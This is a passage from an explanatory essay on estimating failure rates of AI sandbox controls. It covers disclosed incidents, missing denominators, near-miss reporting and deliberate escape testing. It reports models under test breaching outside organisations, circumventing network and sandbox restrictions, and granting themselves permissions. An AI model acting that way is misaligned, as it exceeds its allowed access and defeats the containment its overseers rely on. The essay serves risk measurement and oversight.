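Developers can learn about some control failures before they sell a model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside organisations.

According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic describes such failures more generally in its listing documents, saying that models have been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions. A *sandbox* is a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting other systems.

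A misconfigured test and a model that gets around a working sandbox need different remedies. If someone left a connection open by mistake, a second person could check the settings before each test, which is variance management in FAIR-CAM's terms. If the sandbox was configured as intended, more checking would not help and the developer would need a stronger sandbox.

Companies may also share a weakness. If two developers hire the same contractor to run their tests, one wrong network setting could let models out of the test environment at both. Their two disclosures would be evidence of a single fault, the kind of shared failure that the beta-factor model represents. An analyst who counted them as independent would overestimate how often such faults occur and underestimate how many developers one fault can affect.

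### The missing denominator

Disclosed incidents show that a control can fail, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times it could have failed. Three incidents in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 0.3%, while three in a million would be 0.0003%. Even if the number of runs were known, three incidents would give only a rough estimate. If the incidents were independent, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about one fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times it.

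The number of runs is not always the right denominator. A sandbox does nothing in a run where the model never tries to leave, so such a run gives no evidence that the sandbox works. Nuclear engineers likewise count how often a pump fails when the plant needs it. The following invented figures compare two developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed | 3 | 2 |
| Test runs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
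| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 30 | 2 |
| Runs in which the model tried to leave | 300 | 20 |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 1% | 10% |

Developer A has more incidents than developer B, and its rate per run is 15 times as high, because its model tries to leave far more often. But A's controls stopped 99% of attempts, compared with 90% at B. Public reports that gave only the number of incidents, or only the numbers of incidents and runs, would make A look worse even though its controls are better.

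Blocked attempts appear only in the developer's logs, where someone has to look for them, and successful attempts can also go unnoticed. If a developer reviews a random 10% of its runs and finds three incidents, the total is probably around 30. A developer that reviews all of its runs will tend to disclose more incidents than an equally safe competitor that reviews few.

To estimate a failure rate and the resulting loss, an analyst would need each developer to report:

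- the number of test runs for each model and test configuration
- the number of runs in which the model tried to reach outside systems, and how many attempts the controls blocked
- the share of runs reviewed, and how the developer selected them
- the contractor involved and any settings shared with other clients
- the cost to each outside organisation, including cases with no cost

AIUC has proposed to the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions classify each AI incident by its cause, its consequences, the time taken to detect it, the providers involved and the control that limited the loss. The proposal also covers *near misses*, events that could have become incidents but did not, for example because a control worked. Full reporting of near misses would reveal many blocked attempts. But the proposed categories don't include the total number of runs or the share that someone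 reviewed, so an analyst couldn't calculate a rate.

Even a developer with complete records would learn slowly from ordinary tests. If 3% of attempts to leave a sandbox succeeded, the developer would still have a 22% chance of seeing no successes in 50 attempts.

Deliberate tests provide evidence about a sandbox faster than incident records do. A developer can place the sandbox inside a second closed environment and have models or human experts try to escape. If 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind was below about 0.3%. An insurer would have to wait years to observe that many attacks on its policyholders. The result might not apply to a more capable model, and the developer would still have to estimate how often models try to escape in ordinary use and how much harm an escape causes.
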